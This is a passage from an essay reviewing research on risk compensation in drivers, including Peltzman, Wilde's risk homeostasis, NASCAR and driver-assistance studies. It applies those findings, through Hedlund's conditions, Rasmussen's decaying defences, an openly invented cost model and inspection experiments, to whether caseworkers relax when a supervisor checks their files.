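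Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government had expected 5,536. The gap need not mean a much larger offset, because people who obey a new belt law tend to be cautious and so have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans allowed for this and found that deaths had fallen about as much as expected. He put the offset for belts between 10% and −20%, where a negative figure means that drivers became more careful. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change speed when they put on a belt or took one off.

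The most direct study of airbags followed individual drivers. Winston and colleagues combined a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with official records of their accidents from 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags, which could make airbags seem more effective than they are. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no significant effect of airbags on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

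The study had too little data to support that conclusion. Airbags reduce injuries rather than prevent collisions, and the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Between 12% and 32% of the cars had airbags, depending on the year, so a proportional share would be three or four of those accidents. The 20% reduction in injuries that engineers expected would have prevented fewer than one of them. The study also had no data on driving speed.

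### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids some of these difficulties because officials record every accident and the same drivers return to the same tracks. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and found strong support for the idea that drivers offset some of the benefit of safer cars by driving more recklessly. According to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), they used 21 years of accident reports and found that drivers had more accidents as cars became safer, but total injuries still fell.

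*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) studied a restraint that limits how far a driver's head and neck move in a crash. After NASCAR made it compulsory, accidents per race rose while serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared. The danger to spectators and pit crews increased, as Peltzman's theory would predict for people the device doesn't protect. Because the rule applied across the sport, other changes at around the same time could account for some of the extra accidents.

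*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that, on average, riskier driving completely offset the safety changes, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to respond to better protection by driving faster, because a fraction of a second can decide a race. The results show that people can respond this way, but commuters gain much less from driving faster.

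### Warnings and partial automation

Newer cars record how people drive, so researchers can measure the behaviour that Peltzman had to infer from deaths. *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings* (Yang, Agarwal and Konana, 2025) used sensor data from a large carmaker. The sample contained 195,743 vehicles, according to Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, and only some had warning systems.

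Drivers with blind-spot warnings, which signal that another car is alongside, braked hard 6.8% less often and sped 9.3% less often than drivers without them. Drivers with lane-departure and forward-collision warnings braked hard 5.7% more often and sped 5.3% more often. Both differences in speeding grew with each month of use. People who choose a car with warnings may differ from those who don't, but that alone would not explain why the differences grew after purchase.

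Yang and colleagues suggest that urgent alarms trigger automatic reactions, while a blind-spot light gives drivers time to think and learn. This remains a guess, because the sensors recorded only how people drove. Hard braking is also an awkward measure of risk here, because it may be the right response to a collision warning. The rise in speeding is better evidence of compensation.

Even so, New Atlas reports that in the same study the urgent warnings reduced collisions by 15% and the blind-spot warnings reduced them by 19%. Yang and colleagues calculate that extra speeding and extra hard braking each reduced the benefit of the urgent warnings by about 1.7%. If that figure means percentage points of the collision rate rather than a share of the benefit, each behavior offset about 10% of the benefit, and the two together offset about 18%.

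Systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible seem to change behaviour more. Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, recorded 24 drivers for a month each, over about 38,000 miles in Teslas and Cadillacs. Drivers sped for significantly longer and by slightly more with the automation on than when they drove manually, but they may have switched it on mainly where speeding was easy. Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies for the UK government in *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* and found that drivers were less attentive and aware with such systems than when driving manually. These drivers are supervising a machine's work, so their inattention is evidence of checkers relaxing, rather than of workers relaxing because someone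 will check their work later.

Crash records do not clearly show whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash-avoidance system. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the automation, so something else about the cars or their drivers probably explains it. The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that it halves rear-end crashes when combined with a collision warning. That figure comes from crashes on real roads, so it already includes any safety benefit lost to careless driving.

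### How large an offset, and from which devices?

Evans sorted safety measures by how people responded to them. Drivers can hardly react to beams inside car doors, because most don't know the beams are there. Tyres that grip better are easier to notice and to exploit. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but still had a larger margin against skidding. The table uses his estimates alongside the later ones.

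| Device or measure | Offset | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Beams inside car doors | About 0% | Evans reasoned this from drivers' ignorance of the beams |
| Seat belts | −20% to 10% | Evans judged the range from several kinds of evidence |
| Blind-spot warnings | Below 0% | Buyers may differ from other drivers |
| Lane-departure and collision warnings | About 2% to 18% | The size depends on how one reads the 1.7% figures |
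| Studded tyres | Between 0% and 100% | The study measured speed on a curve, not crashes |
| NASCAR head-and-neck restraint | Above 0% but well below 100% for drivers | People outside the cars faced more danger |
| Formula One safety changes, 1963–1973 | About 100% | Racing rewards speed far more than commuting does |

For seat belts and warnings on public roads, the better evidence supports an offset of roughly zero to a fifth, and some measures make drivers more careful. Larger offsets, like the 74% in Evans and Herman's junction experiment, are plausible for equipment that lets drivers corner or accelerate faster. Winston and colleagues' airbag finding would imply a complete offset if it were reliable, but the sample had too few injuries to distinguish a complete offset from none.

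## Do people hold their risk at a fixed level?

Researchers' estimates of the offset for car safety measures range from below zero to about 100%. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that most offsets should eventually reach 100%. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he proposed that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that people are willing to accept. If the same were true in the welfare office, the supervisor would make no lasting difference, because the caseworker would take less care until 2% of decisions again reached claimants with an error.

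### Wilde's feedback loop

Wilde compared drivers to a house with a thermostat, because he thought they keep their accident risk near a set level, a process he called risk homeostasis. As he describes it in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), drivers compare the risk they perceive with the amount they are willing to accept. If the road feels more dangerous than that, they take more care, and if it feels safer, they take less. Their combined driving produces the year's accidents, which affect how dangerous the roads then seem, and the cycle repeats. People may take months or years to notice a change in the accident rate, so a new safety measure can reduce accidents for a while before drivers start taking less care and the reduction is lost.

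A thermostat that reacts slowly lets the temperature swing further but doesn't change its average. Wilde thought that drivers who judge risk badly similarly let their risk vary more without changing its average, as long as their mistakes go in both directions. Only errors consistently in one direction would cause a lasting difference between the risk people accept and the risk they run.

The target level of risk depends on the expected benefits and costs of taking risks and of being careful. Paying couriers per delivery gives them a reason to accept more risk, while a bonus for a year without accidents gives them a reason to accept less. Because only the target lies outside the feedback loop, Wilde expected lasting improvements only from measures that lower it. Better brakes, wider roads and driver training don't change the target, so he expected people to respond by driving faster or travelling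 more.

Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives Wilde's formula for a population:

total accident loss = *R* × *H* × *N*

Here *R* is the average target risk per hour, *H* is the average hours each person spends on the road, and *N* is the number of people. The formula has no term for the safety of the cars. The table applies it to an invented country where a million people each spend 300 hours a year on the road and a new device halves the risk of injury at any given speed.

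| | Average speed | Injuries per million hours | Injuries per million km | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 40 km/h | 100 | 2.5 | 30,000 |
| With the device, if nobody drives differently | 40 km/h | 50 | 1.25 | 15,000 |
| With the device, on Wilde's theory | 50 km/h | 100 | 2.0 | 30,000 |

Wilde's theory predicts that each kilometre becomes safer but the country has as many injuries as before, so a fall in accidents per kilometre is not enough to refute it. Wilde applied the theory to both accidents per hour and accidents per person, although both can stay constant only if people keep spending the same amount of time on the road.

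Wilde makes a stronger claim than Peltzman, who leaves the size of the offset open. Under Wilde's theory, a partial offset or a backfire can last only if people keep misjudging the risk or their target level of risk changes.

It is not clear why the target should stay the same when a car becomes safer. Wilde described it as the level of risk that gives people the most overall benefit from travelling. A seat belt reduces the expected disadvantages of driving fast, which are one of the four factors that set the target, so the target could change. Wilde therefore needed evidence that people usually return to the old level.

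### Taxis in Munich

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich study that used these brakes to test Wilde's theory. The researchers hypothesized that the brakes would not reduce accidents, because the brakes would not change how much risk drivers accept. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they collected data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes.

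The cabs with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than the others, and their drivers were more careless. Accounts differ on whether these cabs had slightly more accidents or about the same number. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than most comparisons of cars, because cautious drivers could not choose the safer cabs. But finding no fewer accidents implies that drivers fully offset the benefit of the brakes only if the brakes would otherwise have prevented some accidents. In crash data from five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes ran into the car ahead on wet roads about a third less often, but other cars hit them from behind about 30% more often. That increase may be due to how quickly cars with anti-lock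 brakes stop. If so, total accidents might barely change even if every driver stayed equally careful. The taxi study's accident records and behaviour data also came from different years, so it doesn't directly connect careless driving with particular crashes.

A critic of Wilde has contrasted the Munich taxi result with an IIHS finding that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash. That finding is weak evidence about taxis, because a motorcycle can fall over when a wheel locks and anti-lock brakes may therefore help its rider much more than they help a taxi driver.

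Some of the best support for Wilde's theory comes from a 1992 Finnish experiment, which he also cites. Researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected highway and compared it with 586 km without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate per kilometre did not fall and may have risen. Drivers may well use up all the safety benefit of seeing the road better, but this could happen without a fixed target for risk if they value the extra speed enough.

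Much of Wilde's other evidence concerns speed alone. In New South Wales, for example, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every 30 cm of extra lane width. This is good evidence that drivers adapt to the road, but it can't show that they give up the whole safety gain.

### Sweden changes sides

In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend, which Wilde said took about 18 months. Something similar happened when Iceland switched. Wilde's explanation is that drivers at first overestimated how much more dangerous the roads had become, so they took more care until they gradually learned that they didn't need to.

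The drop in serious accidents is good evidence for one part of the loop, because driving on the right is no safer in itself than driving on the left. During the first two months, fatal accidents were far below average while total accidents were about average. This would make sense if people were driving more slowly and making mistakes that did less harm. But any government making such a change would also publicise it heavily, and some of the extra care may have been a response to the publicity.

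The return to the old trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Once Swedes were used to driving on the new side, their roads and their driving were about as dangerous as before, so almost any theory would predict the old accident rate. Testing whether people restore a fixed level of risk requires a change that makes the roads permanently safer or more dangerous.

Wilde also saw support for risk homeostasis in economic cycles. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* (1994), he linked changes in traffic deaths per head in seven countries to the state of the economy, and concluded that people accept more risk when driving brings them more benefit. But people also drive more when they have jobs to go to and money to spend, which could raise deaths per head even if the risk they accept in each hour of driving never changed.

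### Evans, Robertson and Pless against Wilde

Leonard Evans, who had measured drivers' partial compensation at a junction, tested Wilde's theory against several kinds of accident records in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data* (1986). He found all of them incompatible with a constant number of accidents per hour of driving. He accepted that drivers can cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure, but found that this was not particularly common. He also argued that the only specific accident data offered in support of the theory refuted it.

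Wilde replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis* (1986). He counted seven cases in Evans's paper and rejected each one. He argued that one was consistent with the theory, that another contained an error, and that Evans had overlooked changes in the economy in a third and changes in people's exposure to traffic in a fourth. He dismissed the others as guesswork, incomplete, irrelevant, or unrepresentative. He also said Evans had misunderstood what target risk means.

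Some of these objections may be right. A recession could change both how much people drive and how much risk they accept, so a fall in accidents during a recession is weak evidence about the effect of a new safety device. But the same objection applies to Wilde's own use of accident records. He acknowledged that answering Evans did not make the theory true, and called for well-controlled field experiments instead of old data that people could argue over "ad infinitum".

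*Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (2002) is a debate in the British Medical Journal between Wilde and two critics, Robertson, who had earlier reanalysed Peltzman's data, and the injury researcher Barry Pless. The critics argued that drivers can't keep their risk constant because they seldom experience the harm, and cited lotteries and casinos as evidence of how badly people understand probability. In the invented country above, no driver could detect the device's effect from their own injuries, because they could expect one about every 33 years before the device and about every 67 years with it, if nobody drove differently.

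Drivers do have other information, such as near misses, news of accidents and how the car feels on a bend. These can influence behaviour, but they don't track the true risk closely enough for drivers to hold it at a chosen level. A noisy engine, for example, can make 60 miles per hour feel faster without making it more dangerous.

Robertson and Pless also cited observations of drivers in Newfoundland before and after a seat-belt law, which showed no change in risky driving. They argued that if drivers wanted constant risk, those with airbags would stop wearing seat belts, which does not happen. This second argument is less convincing, because a driver could keep the belt on and compensate by speeding.

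They thought the long decline in American car deaths was the most compelling evidence. From 1964 to 1990, deaths of people in passenger cars fell by nearly two-thirds per mile travelled, and they attributed 90% of the fall to changes in vehicles. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, so a fall per mile could in principle fit it. But to keep deaths per hour constant when each mile had become almost three times as safe, Americans would have had to drive almost three times as fast. The decline is very hard to reconcile with a fixed target for the risk of dying in a car.

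### Can anyone test a theory of target risk?

Wilde could still answer that Americans' target had fallen over those 26 years, or that they had taken more risk in some other way, since his theory covers all losses from accidents and not only deaths in cars. Nobody can rule this out without measuring the target. Adams (1988), in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, called the theory "plausible but untestable" for this reason, and because no single index covers every kind of accident loss. He still thought that researchers frequently underestimated risk compensation.

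Wilde's wider version of the theory is even harder to test. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, he imagined a cigarette half as deadly as existing ones. He suggested that smokers would smoke twice as many and that more people would take up the habit. They would then cut down on other unhealthy activities until the overall death rate was essentially the same. To refute this, a researcher would have to add up the risks in every part of people's lives.

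The evidence on rewards and punishments presents the same difficulty. Fines make risky driving more costly, so they should lower the target, but Wilde thought there was little evidence that punishment works. He blamed side effects such as resentment. Someone else might count the lack of evidence against the theory, and it is hard to say who is right without a way to measure the target.

Wilde had better evidence for rewarding people who work without accidents. He cited a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety programmes, in which incentives and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements. This supports his belief in motivation, but his theory requires engineering to have no lasting effect, not just a smaller one. He also accepted that rewards lead people to report fewer minor accidents, so some of the recorded improvement may not be real.

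### Tests in driving simulators

Simulators let researchers change the danger while keeping everything else the same. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor had 70 people drive a simulated road twice, with slower cars ahead and oncoming traffic. The cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 miles per hour in one drive and 30 to 40 in the other. Passing a faster car takes longer, so the drive with the faster cars left less room for error.

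People had fewer collisions with other vehicles in the supposedly riskier drive, and they pulled out less often when they could see an oncoming car. Hoyes and colleagues interpreted this as overcompensation, meaning that people reacted more strongly than the danger required, and called it the clearest support for the theory so far. The result is good evidence that people can adapt within minutes when the danger is easy to see.

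The support for a fixed level is much weaker. Drivers also went faster and followed other cars more closely in the drive meant to be riskier, although the faster traffic probably caused some of this. Faster traffic also gives people less reason to overtake, so the drive may not have been riskier. Hoyes and colleagues considered this objection and cited two pilot participants who had found the drive more hazardous. They also admitted that Wilde's theory implies "in the short term anything can happen", so more collisions, or no change, would have fitted it too.

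Jackson tested the theory's claim about motivation more directly. Twenty-four people each drove four ten-minute sessions, with a penalty of either 50 cents or two dollars for an accident and fines for exceeding either a high or a low speed limit. They had more accidents when the penalty was 50 cents, while the speed limit made no clear difference. Both results match Wilde's predictions. However, Peltzman's theory also implies that people will have fewer accidents when the cost is higher, and a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest effect of the speed limit.

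### Adaptation without a fixed target

The evidence doesn't support Wilde's claim that people generally return to a fixed level of risk. Seat belts and safer vehicles have produced lasting reductions in deaths, and people often can't perceive their risk well enough to restore it. People can also become careless without aiming for a fixed level of risk, for example when a long run without accidents makes precautions seem unnecessary. Wilde was right, though, that people adjust their behaviour as perceived danger rises or falls, sometimes enough to cancel a safety measure's entire benefit, and that engineers' forecasts can fail if they ignore what people want.

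More recent data suggest that people differ widely in how they respond. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* used a year of national records from Israel and found that cars with safety systems had more speeding tickets. When the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of a general tendency to break rules, the link held only for cases with parking tickets. The records can't establish that the systems caused the speeding, but if only habitual rule-breakers responded, it would be hard to explain this as a whole population returning to its target level of risk. An average offset could then also hide a few people who relax a great deal among many who hardly change.

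## When should findings about drivers hold for reviewers?

Drivers respond strongly to some safety measures and ignore others, so evidence that they sometimes compensate is little help in predicting whether a caseworker whose files go on to a supervisor will do the same. In *Risky Business*, a lecture given in 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the research on risk compensation and proposed four conditions for it. As Vrolix sets them out, people compensate only if they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it. If any one of these conditions is not met, the measure should cause little or no compensation.

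### Hedlund's conditions in a car and in an office

According to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* (2015), better brakes "invite" people to drive faster because drivers can feel the difference. Shatterproof windscreens don't have this effect, because drivers seldom think about them. A driver who brakes on a wet road also finds out within seconds how well the tyres grip. A caseworker knows that the supervisor will read the file but not how good the check is, so any drop in the caseworker's care will depend on a belief about the check that may be badly wrong.

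People may sometimes respond to protection without noticing it. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had participants wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although they faced no danger that a helmet could reduce. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. This challenges Hedlund's visibility condition, but a laboratory score is very different from the care someone takes over a benefit claim, and most reviewers know that a second person will sign.

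Drivers and reviewers differ more on the condition about being affected. A seat belt protects the driver, whereas the supervisor mainly protects claimants and gives the caseworker only some protection from blame, embarrassment or distress at having harmed someone. The caseworker may respond less to the added protection than a driver would, because the caseworker has less at stake. But a caseworker who overrates the supervisor won't get hurt and learn from it, as a driver who overrates the brakes may.

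Vrolix reports that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent crashes, such as better brakes, than for measures that reduce injuries, such as airbags. One explanation is that drivers can feel brakes working every day. The supervisor's check is only partly like an airbag. Both limit the harm from a mistake without making the mistake less likely, which would suggest that caseworkers hardly relax. But a crash is still frightening and expensive when the airbag works, whereas a caseworker may face no consequences if the supervisor quietly corrects a mistake.

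There is some evidence that people respond to protection somebody else provides. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people stood nearer to someone wearing a mask, but describes the compensation as "at best partial". The mask also protects the person who moves closer, so the motive to respond is more personal than it would be in the welfare office.

Drivers and reviewers both have motives to take less care. A driver who takes less care may arrive sooner, and a caseworker who skips a second reading may finish the day's files sooner or avoid some tedium. The caseworker's motive may be more constant, because traffic often prevents a driver from speeding, but a caseworker can always give a file less attention. Targets for the number of files completed make the motive stronger.

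Some people become more careful instead. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe two groups of delivery drivers who met a safety goal. The drivers who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues think a sense of personal choice caused this. They also point out that people who chose to wear masks outdoors kept further away from others, although those people were probably more cautious to begin with. If Garza and colleagues are right about choice, caseworkers who asked for a second reader should relax less than caseworkers whose managers imposed one.

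Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers need an opportunity to compensate as well as a motive. They usually have the opportunity, because police enforce few traffic laws rigorously. Managers can control office work more tightly, for example by making caseworkers open every document and complete every field before the software accepts a decision. This may stop caseworkers from skipping steps, but it can't make them think about what they read. If caseworkers relax under tight control, they should therefore do so by paying less attention instead of skipping steps, and inattention is harder for a manager to notice.

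Vrolix also describes a condition, proposed by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, that could help predict where people will relax. They are more likely to relax when a measure reduces a danger they already take extra care to avoid. Drivers who slow down for a narrow road will speed up when engineers widen it. In the welfare office, caseworkers probably give the most attention to the kinds of claims that have caused trouble before, such as those with irregular earnings. They could therefore relax the most on those claims, where mistakes may also be the hardest for the supervisor to spot.

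### What reviewers learn about their mistakes

Drivers get some warning from near misses and from how the car handles, but a caseworker who approves a wrong decision usually notices nothing. The claimant may not realise that the decision is wrong, or may appeal months later to a different department.

Caseworkers may hear about far more of their errors after a supervisor is added, if the supervisor returns each mistake to the person who made it. But if the supervisor corrects mistakes without mentioning them, caseworkers hear about even fewer than before, because fewer claimants have cause to complain. Caseworkers who get no files back also can't tell whether their work was accurate or the supervisor didn't read it.

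### A model of one caseworker's choice

Hedlund's conditions help predict whether people will respond to a check, but not how much. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data from real workers.

The caseworker chooses an error rate, *q*. Care costs *a*/*q* per file, so halving the error rate doubles the cost in time and effort. An escaped error costs the caseworker *L*, through blame, damage to their reputation or distress. An error that the supervisor catches costs *P*, perhaps an awkward conversation. The caseworker believes that the supervisor catches a share *d* of errors. The expected cost of each file is then:

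cost = *a*/*q* + *q* × [(1 − *d*)*L* + *dP*]

A lower error rate raises the cost of care, and a higher one raises the expected cost of mistakes. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

*q* = √(*a* / [(1 − *d*)*L* + *dP*])

Without a supervisor, every error causes the caseworker a loss of *L*. With one, the caseworker expects some errors to be caught, and the loss from those is *P* instead. The check therefore reduces care only if *P* is less than *L*, that is, if the caseworker would rather the supervisor catch an error than miss it.

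The table uses *a* = 0.04 and *L* = 100. The actual catch rate determines how many errors escape, but only the believed catch rate affects how careful the caseworker is.

| Situation | Believed catch rate | Actual catch rate | *P* | Caseworker's error rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | – | – | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Good check, judged correctly | 80% | 80% | 10 | 3.8% | 0.76% |
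| Weak check, judged correctly | 40% | 40% | 0 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Weak check, overrated | 95% | 40% | 0 | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Weak check, overrated, with costly corrections | 95% | 40% | 50 | 2.8% | 1.7% |

With the good check, the caseworker makes nearly twice as many errors but fewer than half as many escape, an offset of 22%. With the overrated check, more than twice as many errors escape as with no supervisor. The harm comes from overrating the supervisor, since the same weak check is still worth having when the caseworker judges it correctly, even though caught errors carry no penalty.

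The amount of overrating needed for a backfire depends on how good the check really is. If caught errors cost the caseworker nothing and the actual catch rate is *c*, the check backfires when:

*d* > 1 − (1 − *c*)²

The right-hand side is the share of errors that two such checks would catch if they worked independently in sequence. Adding a supervisor therefore backfires only if the caseworker expects one supervisor to catch more errors than two actually would. A check that catches 40% of errors backfires if the caseworker believes it catches more than 64%. For a check that catches 80%, the threshold is 96%.

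This is a reason to improve a check without making it look better. In *Perceived risk and behavioural feedback*, Howarth (1987) similarly advises that safety programmes should reduce actual risk as much as possible while changing perceived risk as little as possible. The welfare office could avoid presenting the supervisor as a safety net, but it couldn't hide the quality of the check for long if the supervisor returned the errors.

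Raising *P* also helps. In the table's last row, the caseworker still believes that the supervisor catches 95% of errors, but being corrected is unpleasant enough to prevent a backfire. A check can even make people more careful. Suppose that most escaped errors are never traced to the caseworker, so *L* is only 10, while having a file returned is embarrassing enough to make *P* 40. If the check catches 80% of errors and the caseworker knows this, the caseworker's own error rate falls from 6.3% to 3.4%. Drivers have no close equivalent, because a crash softened by a safety device is hardly ever worse for them than the same crash without it.

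The results depend on how much effort care is assumed to take, as the complete offset in the textbook model of driving did. In this model, a caseworker who judges the check correctly offsets at most half of the expected gain. If the effort were −*a* × ln(*q*) instead, and caught errors carried no penalty, the offset would be exactly 100%. With other formulas, a check could backfire even if the caseworker judged it correctly, as the safety device did for the invented driver who valued speed most. Predicting the offset in a real office would require measuring how much effort it takes to avoid errors there.

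### Rasmussen's account of decaying defences

The caseworker in the model weighs the trade-offs and decides to take less care. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how people can gradually take less care without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Rasmussen studied industrial safety and was interested in plants with defence in depth, meaning several independent safeguards, so that one failure can't cause an accident.

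In Rasmussen's account, people constantly vary how they do their jobs and discover which ways take less effort, while managers press for ways that cost less. Both push working practices towards the limit of what is safe. People would pull back if crossing that limit had an obvious effect, but when there are several safeguards, a lapse in one has no visible effect because the others still work. Under constant pressure to cut costs, he wrote, the defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time".

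In an earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argued that drivers survive rush hour in Paris because they see the effects of their slips immediately and can correct them, whereas staff in a plant with layered defences may see no effect at all. On this view, evidence about drivers could lead us to underestimate the danger to review systems, because reviewers in an office don't get the warnings that drivers do.

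One of Rasmussen's main examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions in separate parts of the business, including excess passengers, overloaded trucks, pressure to save time, and the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, which changed how the crew docked. Each decision-maker was trying to run their own part efficiently and couldn't easily see how much of the safety margin others had already used.

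The same thing could happen in the welfare office if the caseworker stops comparing claims with payslips and the supervisor stops opening attachments. Neither shortcut does much harm while the other person is still careful. Suppose the two shortcuts are independent and each begins after an average of 100 careful days. If someone notices and corrects each shortcut after a day, both will be in use on about one day in 10,000. If each lasts 25 days, both will be in use on one day in 25.

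Rasmussen concluded that organisations would gain more by finding hidden errors sooner than by making them rarer. Halving how often shortcuts begin has the same effect as halving how long they last, but his advice makes sense because their duration is easier to reduce. A weekly audit could cut how long a shortcut lasts from months to days, but few managers could get their staff to start taking shortcuts 25 times less often.

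In the decay that Rasmussen describes, the supervisor's work hides the results of the caseworker's shortcuts. This would happen even if the caseworker didn't know that the supervisor existed, so it isn't strictly upstream relaxation. Claimants would be no better off for the distinction, and neither Hedlund's visibility condition nor keeping the check secret would protect against the decay.

Rasmussen accepted that people often use up an added safety margin, citing the Munich taxi study, but he doubted that they were trying to keep their risk constant. He thought they worked close to the point of losing control because they responded to how the car or machine behaved, rather than to "an abstract variable such as 'risk'". This would also explain why a safety measure might backfire. If a new design gives people more room before they lose control but makes it harder to regain control, they may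 move up to the new limit and have worse accidents.

His evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. These show that defences had decayed before some accidents, but not how often defences decay under cost pressure, because nobody investigates the plants where people maintained the safeguards. The navigator's spot check before the Minot flight would fit his account, but the navigator may simply have trusted the people who had prepared the load.

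### What better feedback should change

Deliberate relaxation and gradual decay can look the same, but they imply different responses to feedback. In the model, feedback matters only if it changes what the caseworker believes about the supervisor or the consequences of an error. In Rasmussen's account, feedback matters because it shows people their own lapses and how close they are to the limit. The predictions in the table follow from these two accounts.

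| Change in feedback | If caseworkers choose how careful to be | If care decays unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| They learn that the supervisor misses more than they thought | More care | Little change unless they also see their own lapses |
| They learn that the supervisor catches more than they thought | Less care | Little change |
| Their errors come back privately and without consequences | No improvement, and perhaps less care if they conclude that the supervisor is reliable | More care, because lapses become visible |
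| Their errors come back and count in their appraisals | More care | More care |

A particularly useful test would therefore be to tell people that the check on their work catches more errors than they thought. Suppose a caseworker believes the supervisor catches 40% of errors, then learns that the supervisor catches 80%. With *P* at 10 and the other values unchanged, the caseworker's error rate rises from 2.5% to 3.8%. Escaped errors rise from 0.5% to 0.76%, so claimants receive more wrong decisions even though the feedback is accurate.

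Rasmussen expected people who could see the limit to give up excessive precautions as well as dangerous shortcuts, and thought they could then work more efficiently and still be safer. He had less faith in safety campaigns, which he thought worked only while someone kept up the pressure. He also warned that when a separate safety programme succeeds, it produces no visible result, so managers looking for savings are likely to cut it first. A monthly count of the errors in caseworkers' files before the supervisor corrects them would give the office a result it could see.

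*Information, assessment, or decision* (2025) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which real-time feedback alone had little effect on drivers' speed or following distance. The researchers concluded that drivers easily identified the risks but too often found them acceptable. Feedback that suggested a specific action influenced drivers most, and the researchers thought incentives might work even better.

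This result fits the idea that drivers choose their level of risk, but it is a poor guide to what caseworkers would do. Drivers can already see the speedometer and the car ahead, so they learned little from the feedback, whereas caseworkers may never have seen their own error rate. If having their errors returned made caseworkers more careful even when nobody else knew, that would favour Rasmussen's account, though private embarrassment could have the same effect by raising *P*. Experiments on accountability test the other possibility more directly, because they vary whether people expect to answer for their work.

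## What happens in experiments when people know of another check?

In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups the same work and tell only one group that someone else will check it. If that group does worse, upstream relaxation is the likely cause. Few experiments make this comparison; most study the person who checks second, or two people who share a task.

### People who go first

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran two experiments modelled on breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists often read the same X-rays. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E while ignoring the similar letter F. One image in ten contained an E. Each image was blurred except under a small window that the participant moved around, so the computer could record how much of the image they inspected and for how long. After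 36 seconds on a set of four images, the frame turned pink as a hint to move on.

In the blinded experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors and 21 believed they were the second. Neither partner could see the other's marks, and Cymek told them only their combined result would count. Nobody actually had a partner, but the program made people log in together and flashed an icon when a folder supposedly moved from one inspector to the other. The other experiment had 19 people in each group, and its first inspectors believed their partner would see their marks.

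| | Alone, blinded experiment | First of two, marks hidden | Alone, other experiment | First of two, marks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each image inspected | 88.6% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| Targets found, out of nine per block of 80 images | 3.58 | 4.47 | 3.51 | 4.36 |
| Agreement with "I put maximum effort into the search task" (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 5.79 | 5.89 | 5.89 |

First inspectors whose marks were hidden examined as much of each image as people working alone, although Cymek had predicted that they would relax. They also found slightly more targets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

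A real loss could still produce a non-significant result in groups this small. The published averages and test statistics imply rough 95% confidence intervals for the difference between first inspectors and people working alone. With hidden marks, the interval runs from about zero to 1.8 more targets found per block by first inspectors. With visible marks, it runs from 0.3 fewer to 2.0 more. If first inspectors did find 0.3 fewer, they would miss about 5% more targets than people working alone. The same relative increase in the welfare office would raise the caseworker's error rate from 2% to 2.1%.

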